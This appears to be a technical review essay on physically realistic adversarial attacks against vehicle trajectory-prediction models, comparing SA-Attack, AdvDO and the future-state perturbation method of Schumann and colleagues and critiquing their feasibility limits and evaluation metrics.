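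The nuScenes limit on lateral acceleration allows turns at low speed that are too tight for a car. At 10 m/s, it requires a turning radius of at least 107 metres, which any car can manage. At 2 m/s the minimum falls to 4.3 metres, and at 1 m/s to 1.1 metres, less than the width of the car. Schumann and colleagues cap curvature at 0.2 per metre in their own attack, which keeps the radius at 5 metres or more. Cao and colleagues show a search-attack trajectory that turns by nearly 90 degrees within a short distance, and about a tenth of the trajectories broke their curvature limit.

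They then constrained the search attack with limits taken from real vehicles, including one on curvature. This eliminated the violations but also nearly all of the attack's effect on the forecasts. AdvDO stayed within its curvature limit and still caused large errors, so harmful trajectories exist within such a limit. The search attack probably misses them partly because it scales the whole perturbation at once.

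### Driving towards a harmful shape

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *SA-Attack* that fixed limits cannot suit both fast and slow traffic, and that searching under tight limits tends to get stuck on a weak perturbation. Their speed-adaptive method first searches for a harmful path without checking whether a car could drive it, then has a simulated car follow that path as closely as it can.

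The first stage starts from 20 random perturbations and adjusts them with PGD to increase the prediction error, subject only to the 1-metre displacement limit. The attack then joins the best result to the recorded position just before the history and to the first recorded future position. Yin and colleagues call this the reference trajectory and acknowledge that it may not be feasible.

For the second stage they use pure pursuit, a standard path-following method. The simulated car steers towards a point on the reference trajectory some distance ahead. If that distance is p and the point lies ϑ to the side of the car's current heading, the desired curvature is

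κ = 2ϑ / p²

A vehicle model limits how quickly the curvature can change, much as a driver needs time to turn the wheel. The car then advances 0.2 metres along a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes at a constant rate with distance. The calculation repeats until the car reaches the end of the reference trajectory. The attack samples the driven path at equal intervals and gives those positions to the predictor. The car cannot follow sharp zigzags, so the final history only approximates the harmful shape.

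The method adapts to speed by setting the look-ahead distance p to 2v, where v is the scene's average speed, so p is the distance the car covers in 2 seconds. This gives a desired curvature of ϑ/(2v²) and therefore a lateral acceleration of ϑ/2. A point 1 metre to the side requires a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at any speed, so the car turns more gently the faster it goes. Aiming at the recorded future also brings the car back towards its original path by the end of the history.

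Yin and colleagues tested 100 scenes from each dataset:

| Predictor and dataset | ADE, clean / attacked (m) | FDE, clean / attacked (m) | Miss rate, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 4.34 / 7.43 | 10.39 / 16.04 | 21% / 42% |
| GRIP++, ApolloScape | 1.66 / 3.93 | 3.18 / 7.01 | 2% / 26% |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 / 7.31 | 11.26 / 17.92 | 19% / 56% |
| Trajectron++, ApolloScape | 1.00 / 4.28 | 2.24 / 7.37 | 0% / 28% |
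| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 1.99 / 5.34 | 5.38 / 10.83 | 2% / 9% |

Overall, ADE rose by 120% and FDE by 82%. Acceleration in the perturbed histories never exceeded 1.8 m/s², and it stayed below 0.4 m/s² in about 28% of them. With a re-implemented search attack, about 10% of the histories exceeded 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. On nuScenes, SA-Attack did about as well as the search attack against GRIP++ and clearly better against Trajectron++, with and without a map.

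The comparison is not entirely fair to the search attack. Yin and colleagues ran both methods for at most 50 iterations, while Zhang and colleagues had used up to 100. The published nuScenes limits would also have ruled out the accelerations above 6 m/s², so either those histories came from ApolloScape or the re-implementation used looser limits.

It is also unclear how much of the added error comes from the adversarial shape of the path. Sampling the driven path at equal intervals seems to make the car travel at nearly constant speed, so a car that was braking in the recording may appear to cruise. This change in speed alone could make the forecast less accurate. Rebuilding the unperturbed histories with the same controller and measuring the error could separate the two effects, but Yin and colleagues compare the attack only with the original recordings.

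Li and colleagues criticise hand-set constraints more generally, including those on control inputs, because they consider them too simple to capture real vehicle dynamics. This criticism also applies to SA-Attack, whose vehicle model includes a hand-set limit on how fast the curvature can change. But SA-Attack builds each history by simulating a drive, so the positions must form a continuous path, which separate limits on each position cannot guarantee.

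## Feasibility through a model of the vehicle

SA-Attack first finds a harmful path and then simulates a car driving it. The search can also include the vehicle model from the start. In that case, the tester perturbs the control inputs behind the recorded motion, acceleration a and path curvature κ, and the model converts them into positions for the predictor. Every history the search considers therefore comes from the vehicle model, and the limits apply to quantities a driver controls with the pedals and steering wheel.

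The method comes from tests of whole driving systems. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) perturbs the acceleration of nearby cars and how quickly the curvature of their paths changes, within set bounds, to make a self-driving car collide or drive uncomfortably. It finds these perturbations by black-box search. *KING* (2022) instead uses gradients through the vehicle model to find actions that make other cars collide with the self-driving car. AdvDO also uses gradients, but to perturb the history that a trajectory predictor receives.

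### The kinematic bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model replaces a car's two front wheels with one wheel in the middle of the front axle, and does the same at the back. It assumes that the wheels never slide sideways. The car's state consists of its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v. In the form Schumann and colleagues use, one time step is

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜΔt,  θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜκₜΔt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁ cos θₜ₊₁ Δt,  yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ₊₁ sin θₜ₊₁ Δt

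A car with 2.7 metres between its axles must turn its front wheels nearly 30 degrees to follow a path with a curvature of 0.2 per metre (a turning radius of 5 metres).

The inverse equations recover the control inputs from a known motion:

aₜ = (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) / Δt,  κₜ = (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) / (vₜΔt)

Speed and heading come from the length and direction of the step between successive positions. (The appendix to AdvDO prints a formula that takes the heading from the position itself, presumably by mistake.) Because the curvature formula divides by speed, it is very sensitive to noise when a car is barely moving. At 0.5 m/s and ten samples a second, a car moves 5 centimetres per step. A sideways error of 1 centimetre then changes the heading by about 0.2 radians and the curvature by about 4 per metre, which is 20 times a car's maximum.

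Suppose a car is driving straight at 10 m/s, with positions half a second apart, and the attacker raises the curvature by 0.02 per metre. The heading changes by 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1 radians at each step. The sideways offset depends on whether the model uses the new heading to compute the next position, as in the equations above, or the old one, as in the equations of Cao and colleagues:

| Time | Heading | Offset using new heading | Offset using old heading | Offset on a true arc |
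|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5.7° | 0.50 m | 0 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 s | 11.5° | 1.49 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.5 s | 17.2° | 2.97 m | 1.49 m | 2.23 m |

The lateral acceleration is v²κ = 100 × 0.02 = 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity, which any car can manage. But within 1.5 seconds the car has moved sideways by most of a lane's width. Limits on the control inputs keep the motion drivable but don't keep it close to the recording, so the attack still needs a displacement limit.

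The table also shows that half-second steps are too coarse for the model to be accurate. After three steps, one version puts the car 74 centimetres too far to the side and the other 74 centimetres short. Smaller time steps reduce the error.

Using control inputs doesn't rule out zigzags either. If the attacker, relative to the original curvature, raises it by 0.02, lowers it by 0.04 and then raises it by 0.02, the first version of the model moves the car half a metre to the side and immediately back. The lateral acceleration peaks at 4 m/s², the same value the position-based estimate gives for moving a single point by half a metre. The advantage of using control inputs is that the attacker can limit them directly.

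### Reconstructing the motion between samples

Because half-second sampling hides brief peaks in acceleration, AdvDO begins by building a denser trajectory through the recorded positions.

The method first draws straight lines between the recorded positions and places extra points along them. The resulting path has sharp corners and is usually not drivable. For example, if a car travels at 10 m/s, its heading changes by 0.1 radians from one half-second segment to the next, and the dense points are 0.1 seconds apart, the inverse equations assign the whole turn to one step. This gives a curvature of 0.1 per metre and a lateral acceleration of 10 m/s². Spread over five steps, the same turn needs only 0.02 per metre and 2 m/s².

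AdvDO smooths out the corners by adjusting the control inputs u to minimise

L_recon = MSE(D, X) + l_dyn

D is the dense trajectory that the vehicle model computes from u, and X is the recorded trajectory. The first term is the mean squared distance between them, which keeps D close to the recorded positions. The second term is a penalty meant to keep heading, speed, acceleration and curvature within limits taken from *AdvSim*. Cao and colleagues run five steps of Adam, which is few if the starting trajectory has sharp corners.

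Many dense trajectories fit the same four positions, and the reconstruction finds only one of them, so the recorded car may have accelerated differently between samples. But if the reconstructed controls stay within their limits, the simulated car can drive through those positions.

### How AdvDO searches

The attack starts from the reconstructed control inputs and changes them to reduce a loss with four terms:

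L_adv = −l_obj + α l_col + β l_bh + γ l_dyn

- *Attack goal.* l_obj is the ADE of the forecast. (The paper prints it with a plus sign but describes maximising it, so the sign here is negative.)
- *Collision avoidance.* l_col averages 1/(d + 1) over the other road users, where d is the distance to each of them.
- *Closeness to the original.* l_bh grows with the distance from the reconstructed trajectory, relative to a tolerance of 1 metre.
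- *Dynamic limits.* l_dyn is the same penalty as in the reconstruction.

Cao and colleagues set α to 0.3 and β to 0.1 by trial. Each round of PGD computes the positions from the controls, runs the predictor, and differentiates the loss through both the predictor and the vehicle model. A change in acceleration at one step alters the speed and position at all later steps, and the gradient accounts for all these effects.

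PGD then returns the controls to their permitted range. This is easy because each acceleration and curvature has its own upper and lower limit, so PGD only has to set any value that crosses a limit to that limit. Unlike in the search attack, excessive steering at one step doesn't shrink the perturbation at the others.

Only these limits on acceleration and curvature are hard constraints. The other conditions are penalties, which a large enough rise in forecast error can outweigh, and the printed weights keep them small. The closeness term is d/ε − σ(d/ε) + 0.5, where d is the distance from the original, ε is the 1-metre tolerance and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The term is about 0.77 at 1 metre and 1.62 at 2 metres. With the weight β at 0.1, moving from 1 metre away to 2 adds 0.085 to the loss, which an extra 9 centimetres of average forecast error is enough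 to offset.

The collision penalty is even weaker. If the target vehicle's centre comes within 1 metre of one of nine other road users instead of staying 10 metres away, the loss rises by only about 0.014, equivalent to 1.4 centimetres of forecast error, even though two cars this close would overlap. *AdvSim* is stricter. It samples a set of feasible, collision-free trajectories and replaces each candidate with the nearest member of that set.

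The printed formula for l_dyn is also flawed. It has the same form as the closeness term but measures each quantity from its lower limit, and its value keeps decreasing as the quantity drops below that limit. An attack that used the formula as printed would therefore benefit from going below the limit, and only the hard limits on the controls would stop it from braking too hard. The code may differ from the formula.

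In practice, the trajectories seem to have been more moderate than the formulas allow. Cao and colleagues report that they stayed closer to the originals than the search attack's trajectories did, on every similarity measure they tried. They also showed five licensed drivers 50 of the trajectories drawn on maps, and the drivers judged an average of 2.2 to break traffic rules. This is some evidence that the paths look like ordinary driving, but people cannot judge from a drawing whether a car's tyres would keep their grip.

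AdvDO has two versions. Opt-init fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets the later positions move. Opt-end fixes the state at the present moment, so the perturbed history ends with the car's recorded position, speed and heading. Opt-end is stricter because the predictor relies heavily on the latest motion. This version also cannot mislead several forecasts in a row.

### Working from positions alone

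Schumann and colleagues use the same change of variable but recover the controls directly from the recorded positions. A single position gives no speed or heading, so they assume that both stay constant over the first two time steps, which makes the first acceleration and curvature zero. After that, they alternate between using the inverse equations to find each control and using the forward equations to update the state. If the attacker leaves the recovered controls unchanged, the model reproduces the recorded positions exactly.

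This direct method avoids the fitting error of a reconstruction, but any noise in the positions passes directly into the controls. It suits their smoothed, finely sampled data, but half-second samples would give only average accelerations.

Schumann and colleagues also handle cars that reverse. Suppose a car creeps forward at 0.1 m/s and rolls back at the same speed 0.1 seconds later. If the method took the direction of travel as the heading, the car would seem to turn 180 degrees within a centimetre, a curvature of over 300 per metre. They therefore treat any apparent turn of more than 90 degrees as a change between forward and reverse. In this example, the heading then stays the same, the speed changes sign, and the acceleration is an ordinary −2 m/s².

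Their third addition is to limit both the change in each control and the resulting value:

−2 ≤ δ_a ≤ 2,  a_min ≤ a + δ_a ≤ a_max  (m/s²)

−0.05 ≤ δ_κ ≤ 0.05,  −0.2 ≤ κ + δ_κ ≤ 0.2  (per metre)

The limits on the change, attributed to AdvDO, keep the driving similar to what was recorded. The limits on the result are meant to keep it physically possible. For example, if a recorded car is already turning with a curvature of 0.18, the attacker can add only 0.02 before reaching the limit on the result, but can subtract the full 0.05 allowed by the limit on the change.

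The limits a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest accelerations in the dataset, which comes from a driving simulator and includes several collisions. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that these extremes make the limits too loose and suggest using a quantile instead. They blame the search attack's impossible accelerations mainly on its failure to limit the change. When they perturbed control inputs and limited the change to 2 m/s², average acceleration in the perturbed histories was only between 0.8 and 1.8 m/s².

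Average curvature was 0.005 to 0.007 per metre, almost the same as the 0.006 in the recordings. This suggests that the attacks worked mainly by changing speed, although an average could hide brief swerves.

Positions depend on all earlier controls, so the attack cannot enforce a displacement limit by clipping each control separately. Schumann and colleagues use their logarithmic penalty for this, which in effect makes 0.9 metres a hard limit. The two methods therefore enforce different things:

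| Quantity | AdvDO | Schumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and curvature | Hard limits | Hard limits on the change and the result |
| Distance from the recording | Penalty | Effectively a hard limit |
| Speed | Penalty | No separate limit |
| Distance from other road users | Penalty | No limit |
| Rate at which curvature changes | No limit | No limit |

### When the tyres would not hold

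A curvature limit of 0.2 per metre is sensible in a car park, where a car can turn that tightly. But at 15 m/s (54 km/h), this curvature requires a lateral acceleration of 225 × 0.2 = 45 m/s², or 4.6 times the acceleration of gravity (g). *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) takes 1 g as the theoretical maximum in curves. A car that tried to take such a curve at this speed would skid off the path, even though every step of the path obeys the bicycle model and the curvature limit.

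The model leaves this out because it contains no forces. In it, the wheels go where they point, at any speed. Polack, Altché and colleagues tested this assumption in 2017 and describe the test in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018). They compared the bicycle model with a much more detailed vehicle model, which includes tyre slip, body roll and the shift of weight between wheels, by calculating the steering angle each one needs to follow a curve of a given radius. The angle is the same at every speed in the bicycle model, but in the detailed model it departs from that value as the car goes faster and the tyres begin to slip.

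They concluded that the bicycle model holds as long as lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road. With μ equal to 1, the value they use in their simulations, the limit is 4.9 m/s². On a road with half the grip, it is 2.5 m/s². The highest curvature that meets the condition falls with the square of the speed:

| Speed | Lateral acceleration at κ = 0.05 | Lateral acceleration at κ = 0.2 | Highest κ below 0.5 g |
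|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 0.196 |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 0.049 |
| 15 m/s | 11.3 m/s² | 45 m/s² | 0.022 |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s² | 80 m/s² | 0.012 |

Limiting the change to 0.05 reduces the problem but does not solve it. If the recorded car is driving straight at 15 m/s, the attacker can still demand an acceleration of 11.3 m/s², which is more than the theoretical maximum. At 10 m/s or less, the same change is roughly within the range where the model holds.

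The 0.5μg rule marks where the bicycle model stops being reliable, but a car may still be able to follow a curve at 0.7 g if the driver steers more than the model calculates. A predictor receives only the path, so such a history could still be a fair test. The rule is therefore a conservative condition for feasibility, and the friction limit of about μg is closer to the real boundary. Polack and colleagues say that their limit may be too strict for emergencies. Other researchers set different limits, even for models with more physics. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one study that treats a bicycle model with simple tyre forces as valid up to 0.4 g, and another that treats the same model as valid only up to 0.2 g.

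The gap matters even for ordinary forecasts. In *Temporally-Continuous Probabilistic Prediction using Polynomial Trajectory Parameterization*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor with a vehicle model in its output, following *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019). They clipped its accelerations to ±8 m/s² and its curvatures to the same ±0.2 per metre. A considerable number of the forecasts still had infeasible lateral accelerations, because nothing limited speed and curvature together. That predictor was trained to be accurate, so an attacker who searches for extremes should produce infeasible lateral accelerations more often.

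Su and colleagues also represented each forecast as a quadratic or cubic function of time, without a vehicle model. The lateral accelerations of these forecasts were much closer to those of real traffic, so requiring a smooth path can prevent some faults that control limits do not.

A direct remedy is to limit lateral acceleration as well as curvature, since the curvature limit alone is too loose at high speeds and the acceleration limit alone is too loose at low speeds. The highest permitted curvature is then the smaller of 0.2 and 0.5μg/v². Polack and colleagues build a similar speed-dependent limit into a motion planner, but they impose it as a penalty. An attack could enforce the limit strictly by going through the history step by step, updating the speed and then clipping the curvature.

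The attacks omit two more limits. The first is on combined braking and turning. Both use the same tyre grip, so the total acceleration √(a² + (v²κ)²) cannot exceed about μg. A car on a dry road can brake at 8 m/s² or corner at 8 m/s², but doing both at once requires 11.3 m/s², which is more than the tyres can provide. Separate limits on acceleration and curvature allow this combination.

The second is a limit on how fast the driver can turn the wheel. The limits of Schumann and colleagues allow the curvature of a straight path to switch from +0.05 to −0.05 per metre within a tenth of a second. In a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, the front wheels would have to turn by about 15 degrees in that time, or roughly 150 degrees a second. Polack and colleagues limit their planner to 0.5 radians (29 degrees) a second. (They print the unit as rad/s², but the quantity is a steering rate.) At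 10 m/s the switch creates a lateral jerk of 100 m/s³, more than 90 times the search attack's limit for nuScenes. Limiting the rate of change of curvature, as *AdvSim* does, would prevent the switch. A displacement limit would not, because each step moves the car only about 5 centimetres sideways.

### Drivable histories and drivable forecasts

AdvDO uses a vehicle model to constrain the history that a predictor receives, while Trajectron++ and the predictor of Cui and colleagues use one to constrain the forecast that they return. A drivable forecast is useful to a planner, but it can still be badly wrong.

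A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 60 metres in six seconds if it holds its speed. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 96 metres, and if it brakes at 2 m/s², it stops after 25 metres. All three paths are easy to drive, and the last two end 71 metres apart. The vehicle model in the output rules out none of them, so the forecast depends on what the network infers from the history. An attacker who changes the history can push the forecast from one drivable path to another.

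The output model can even carry an error from the history into the forecast. It starts from the car's current speed and heading, so if the perturbed history makes the car appear 1 m/s faster, the forecast ends 6 metres further along unless the predicted accelerations compensate. Schumann and colleagues tested Trajectron++ partly because its forecasts are always feasible, and their attacks on control inputs misled it, as AdvDO had before.

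Some robustness tests still change a predictor's inputs without requiring them to be physically consistent. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three models on a test car at intersections in Ingolstadt. The models forecast the test car's own path from 97 numbers, including its speed, its acceleration, the curvature of its lane and the positions of the ten nearest road users. The PGD attack could change each number by up to 0.05, regardless of what it represented. In metric units, that moves a neighbouring car by 5 centimetres but turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. PGD could also change a neighbour's listed distance without changing its coordinates to match.

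Final errors rose from under 0.08 metres to as much as about 8 metres. Mohan and colleagues assume that the attacker has bypassed or compromised the AV's perception, so the altered path doesn't need to be drivable. The result shows how sensitive the models are to corrupted data, but not whether another driver could cause the same errors.

An AV could defend against attacks by applying the inverse equations to each history it observes and flagging any that require impossible controls. Schumann and colleagues expect simple filters of this kind to catch attacks that perturb positions directly. But a history built from permitted control inputs would pass, so the predictor itself would have to be robust to it.

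## When a changed history makes the original future unreachable

Most attacks change the target vehicle's history and then score the forecast against the recorded future, which followed the original history. This test can be unfair even when a real car could drive the changed history.

For example, suppose a car drives straight at a constant 10 m/s in the recording. The attacker makes it accelerate at 0.5 m/s² throughout the 2 seconds of history, so when the forecast begins, the car is 1 metre ahead of its recorded position and 1 m/s faster. This is gentle driving, and it stays within a 1-metre displacement limit. A predictor that extrapolates at a constant 11 m/s places the car 7 metres beyond its recorded position after 6 seconds. The average error over 12 steps is 4.25 metres, more than twice the half-lane threshold that Zhang and colleagues use for a successful attack.

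The recorded future is the correct prediction only if the car can return to its recorded positions on time. To reach the recorded position half a second later, the car would have to brake at 12 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver. It would then be moving at 5 m/s instead of 10, and would have to accelerate at 20 m/s² to reach the next position on time. No ordinary car can do this, so it is hard to say what the predictor got wrong.

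### The case against the recorded future

Schumann and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who intends to turn left across the AV's path and wants the AV to predict otherwise. If the perturbed history leaves the car unable to make the turn when it reaches the junction, a prediction that it won't turn left is correct. The attack still counts as a success because the prediction is scored against the recorded future, in which the car did turn.

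Even a small change to the history can make the original future unreachable. Over a history of 1.2 seconds, a perturbation can add about 1.5 m/s to a car's final speed while keeping it within 0.9 metres of its recorded positions. If the car was going to take a bend of 8 metres radius at 6 m/s, the extra speed raises its lateral acceleration from 4.5 to 7 m/s², which may be possible on a dry road but not on a wet one.

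Their argument has three steps:

1. A forecast error counts against a predictor only if the reference future could have followed the history that the predictor received.
2. An attack that perturbs only the history does not ensure this.
3. Such an attack can therefore score a correct forecast as a failure.

The conclusion follows, and it matters for training too, since adversarial training usually pairs the perturbed history with the recorded future. But Schumann and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, without constraints on the future, the comparison gives no meaningful information about robustness, because the recorded future "no longer has any connection to the perturbed past".

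The car in the first example cannot be at its recorded position half a second later, but it can match the recording again soon afterwards. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.3 seconds and then accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.8 seconds, it is back at its recorded position and speed after 2.1 seconds. It is never more than 1.25 metres ahead of the recording. Because the recorded future is nearly reachable, physical limits alone do not justify an error of 7 metres at the end of the forecast.

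Also, hardly any perturbation of the car's present state leaves the original future exactly reachable. If positions were recorded every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5, the same car would need to brake at 220 m/s² to hit the next one. The criterion only makes sense with a tolerance. With a tolerance of about a metre, many gentle perturbations would meet it over a 6-second forecast.

The 7 metres are excusable because nothing in the perturbed history suggests that the driver is about to brake and return to the timing recorded in the dataset. A future can be reachable and still be the wrong reference, because a predictor has to estimate what a car will probably do, and reachability only establishes what it could do.

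Two earlier attacks partly avoid the problem. The Opt-end version of AdvDO ends the perturbed history in the car's recorded state, so the recorded future remains reachable. Cao and colleagues included it as a stricter attack, without mentioning reachability. It raised the ADE of AgentFormer with a map by 0.40 metres, compared with 1.56 metres for Opt-init, which lets the present state move. Some of that difference may come from sensible extrapolation from a changed state and some may come from real weakness, but the two figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

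SA-Attack, by Yin and colleagues, also steers the car back towards its recorded future. Hagenus (2024) objects that joining the perturbed history directly to the recorded future leaves too little flexibility, and prefers to let the future change slightly as well. His master's thesis preceded the 2025 paper by Schumann and colleagues, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*.

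### Stability without a reference future

A defender of the older attacks could describe them as tests of stability instead of error and lose fairly little. Even if the recorded future is a poor reference, a robust predictor should not change its forecast wildly when the history changes slightly. Measuring this stability takes only two forecasts, one from the recorded history and one from the perturbed history. Measuring accuracy requires a future that belongs to the history used for the forecast, because accuracy is the distance between a forecast and what actually happens.

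The two are connected by the triangle inequality:

‖P(X + δ) − P(X)‖ ≥ ‖P(X + δ) − Y‖ − ‖P(X) − Y‖

If an attack raises the error of a single-path forecast from 0.1 to 4 metres, the forecast must have moved by at least 3.9 metres, whether or not the original future Y is still reachable. Published errors under attack therefore remain useful as measures of sensitivity. The bound is tight when the clean error is small. It is looser for nuScenes models, whose clean errors are around 2 metres, and it doesn't apply directly to best-of-K scores.

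It is hard to say how much change in the prediction is too much. In a survey, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues describe robustness as the ability to make predictions unaffected by spurious features such as sensor noise. If the extra 1 m/s in the example came from a tracking error, the predictor should ideally ignore it. But in the threat model used here the car really does drive faster, and a predictor that ignored real changes in speed would perform badly in ordinary traffic.

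A predictor should therefore change its forecast somewhat when the history changes. In the example, a constant-speed predictor moves its forecast by 7 metres, and few people would call that fragile. They would be more concerned if the same gentle acceleration made the forecast swing into the next lane. Attack papers usually report the total movement of the forecast. One way to distinguish the two cases would be to subtract the movement that a simple extrapolation shows under the same perturbation and report the remainder.

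Some published error increases look too large to result from sensible extrapolation of the changed history. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) attacked Trajectron++ on recordings of German roundabouts with a displacement limit of 0.25 metres, and its average error rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Their attack was designed to keep the original future reachable, so the reachability objection is much weaker here.

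### Perturbing the past and the future together

Schumann and colleagues introduced that attack in 2025. They recover the target vehicle's control inputs for the whole trajectory, including the part the predictor must forecast, then search for perturbations to both parts under the same limits on acceleration and curvature. The vehicle model runs continuously from the first observed state, so the perturbed future begins exactly where the perturbed history ends. The predictor receives only the history.

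In an attack on ADE, the changes to the future controls do not affect the forecast and serve only to bring the car back towards its recorded path. If the search finds a perturbed future that stays close to that path, this shows that the car can still complete the turn after driving the perturbed history.

The logarithmic barrier −ln(d_max − d) defines "close" as a distance d of less than d_max, which is set to 0.9 metres. On the history, Schumann and colleagues try two forms of the barrier. The time-specific form compares positions at the same moment, while the combined form measures the distance to the recorded path and adds a time-specific limit at the last observed position. On the future, they use only the trajectory-specific form, which measures the distance to the recorded path. Hagenus reasons that a car's progress along its path varies naturally with speed, whereas a sideways deviation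 can turn one manoeuvre into another.

The trajectory-specific form restricts timing more than this description suggests. The car's distance from the recorded path grows once the car passes the path's end, so the car cannot finish more than 0.9 metres beyond the last recorded position. It can still run late without penalty.

The barrier also does more than enforce a limit. Its slope is 1/(d_max − d), so it pulls the car towards the recording from the start and pulls harder as the car moves away:

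| Distance from the recording | Slope of the barrier |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.1 |
| 0.4 m | 2 |
| 0.7 m | 5 |
| 0.8 m | 10 |

If each metre of displacement adds 5 metres of forecast error, the search settles at 0.7 metres, short of the 0.9-metre limit, because the barrier penalty there rises as fast as the forecast error. The barrier comes from interior-point optimisation, which normally reduces the barrier's weight as the search proceeds, so this bias fades. The formulas of Schumann and colleagues contain no such weight.

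This pull helps explain why the combined form generally led to smaller perturbations than the time-specific form, even though it gives the car more freedom along its path. Schumann and colleagues point out that the combined form applies two penalties to the last observed position. Under the vehicle model, this also restricts earlier positions, because a car can reach the right place only if it was already roughly on course.

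The vehicle model is essential to the method. When Hagenus perturbed positions directly, adding the constraint on the future did not weaken an ADE attack with the time-specific barrier. The average error was 4.05 metres without the constraint and 4.07 with it. The future positions were not tied to the past ones, so the search could change the history as before and leave the future where it was. When the attack perturbed control inputs instead, the same constraint cut the average error from 1.03 to 0.25 metres.

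Reachability does not explain all of that reduction. Under identical constraints, an attack that maximised only the final error produced an average error of 0.58 metres, more than twice that of the attack on average error. The constraints therefore allowed histories that cause much larger errors than those the attack on average error found. The barrier's pull may have held that search back, and so may the rule that halves the step whenever a position would cross the limit.

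Even with this remedy, Schumann and colleagues measure ADE and FDE against the original future, not the perturbed one. Suppose a car is half a metre behind its recorded position when the forecast begins, and it follows the recorded path 0.9 m/s slower than recorded. After 1.2 seconds it is 1.6 metres behind, which the trajectory-specific barrier permits. A predictor that forecast this exactly would receive an FDE of 1.6 metres. Measuring the distance from the forecast to the nearest permitted future would remove this penalty.

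The forecasts in these tests cover only 1.2 seconds, too short for the car in the opening example to get back on schedule at 2 m/s². Reachability should restrict an attack less over the 6-second forecasts usual on nuScenes. The tests also cover only one situation, in which 16 people in a driving simulator made 1,024 left turns in front of or behind an oncoming AV.

The preprint attacked one predictor on one dataset. The later journal version, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation*, reports significant increases in error and collision rates for two predictors across several datasets. Schumann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most leading models still degrade significantly under attacks of this kind. They also called the method the only available one that is realistic and preserves the target vehicle's original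 behaviour, although Opt-end arguably meets both criteria.

### Concealing a collision

Once the search includes the future, an attacker can look for a future that ends in a crash and a history that gives no warning of it. Schumann and colleagues call this a false negative collision attack. It minimises

minₜ ‖ỹₜ − aₜ‖ + (1/T) Σₜ ‖q̃ₜ − qₜ‖

where ỹₜ is the target vehicle's position in the perturbed future and aₜ is the AV's position. The average of the K predicted paths is q̃ₜ for the perturbed history and qₜ for the recorded one. Minimising the distance to the AV steers the car into it, while minimising the change in the forecast keeps the AV expecting what it would have expected anyway.

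The forecast only has to stay close to the model's own earlier forecast, not to the true future. Hagenus explains that the attack would otherwise have to correct mistakes that predictors make even on clean histories. Here the attack puts no barrier around the car's recorded future path, because it requires the car to leave that path.

A false alarm makes the AV brake unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end crash but often doesn't. In a concealed collision, the AV has no reason to brake until the other car is already heading toward it. The forecasts in these tests come at most 1.2 seconds before the crash. An AV travelling at 15 m/s covers 18 metres in that time and needs 14 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so a delay of about a quarter of a second uses up the remaining 4 metres. However, the attacker has to be willing to crash their own car, which a faked lane change does not require.

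With control inputs, 72% of the perturbed futures hit the AV, while fewer than 2% of the predicted paths did. The perturbed histories were on average only 2 to 3 centimetres from the recorded ones, so the predictor's input was practically normal driving, and its forecasts were about as accurate against the recorded future as they had been without an attack. Schumann and colleagues treat the result as a remarkable success in deceiving the model, but nearly all of the deception came from what the driver did after the forecast, which cannot be part of any predictor's input.

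The 72% therefore seems to measure mostly how often a car turning left near an AV can reach it within 1.2 seconds under the control limits. A planner should allow for that possibility. A predictor could respond only by giving more weight to rare, dangerous futures, which would cause more false alarms. To isolate the effect of the changed history, one could perturb only the future and see how far the collision rate falls. Schumann and colleagues don't report this comparison.

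Attacks on positions reached similar collision rates of 71% to 74%, but these rates are even less informative about the predictor. In one example Hagenus examined, the unconstrained position attack moved one future position onto the AV and left the others unconnected to it.

### Whether it is still the same manoeuvre

All of this assumes that the perturbed car is still performing the recorded car's manoeuvre, which is a separate question from whether the path is drivable. A car can easily go straight on where the recorded car turned left, but that is a different manoeuvre. No car could drive a 20-centimetre zigzag at ten samples a second, even though the zigzag leaves the manoeuvre unchanged. Hagenus calls decisions such as changing lanes or adjusting speed "tactical behaviour".

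Distance from the recorded history is the usual proxy for whether the recorded future is still a fair prediction target. It works tolerably well on an open road, since a car that stays within its lane has not changed lanes, but it fails where drivers make decisions. In the simulator data, the target vehicle either waits at the junction or turns. If a waiting car creeps forward by 0.9 metres, it is within the displacement limit, but another driver would think it was about to go. The car can still stop, so its recorded future remains reachable to within the limit, but it is reasonable to predict that it will turn.

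Traffic rules are another test of a perturbed trajectory, though attacks use few of them. The only rule in AdvDO's loss is collision avoidance, which Cao and colleagues describe as commonsense; the loss has no term for right of way or for driving on the correct side of the road. They relied on the five licensed drivers to check the other rules, and the drivers judged that about 4% of the perturbed trajectories broke one.

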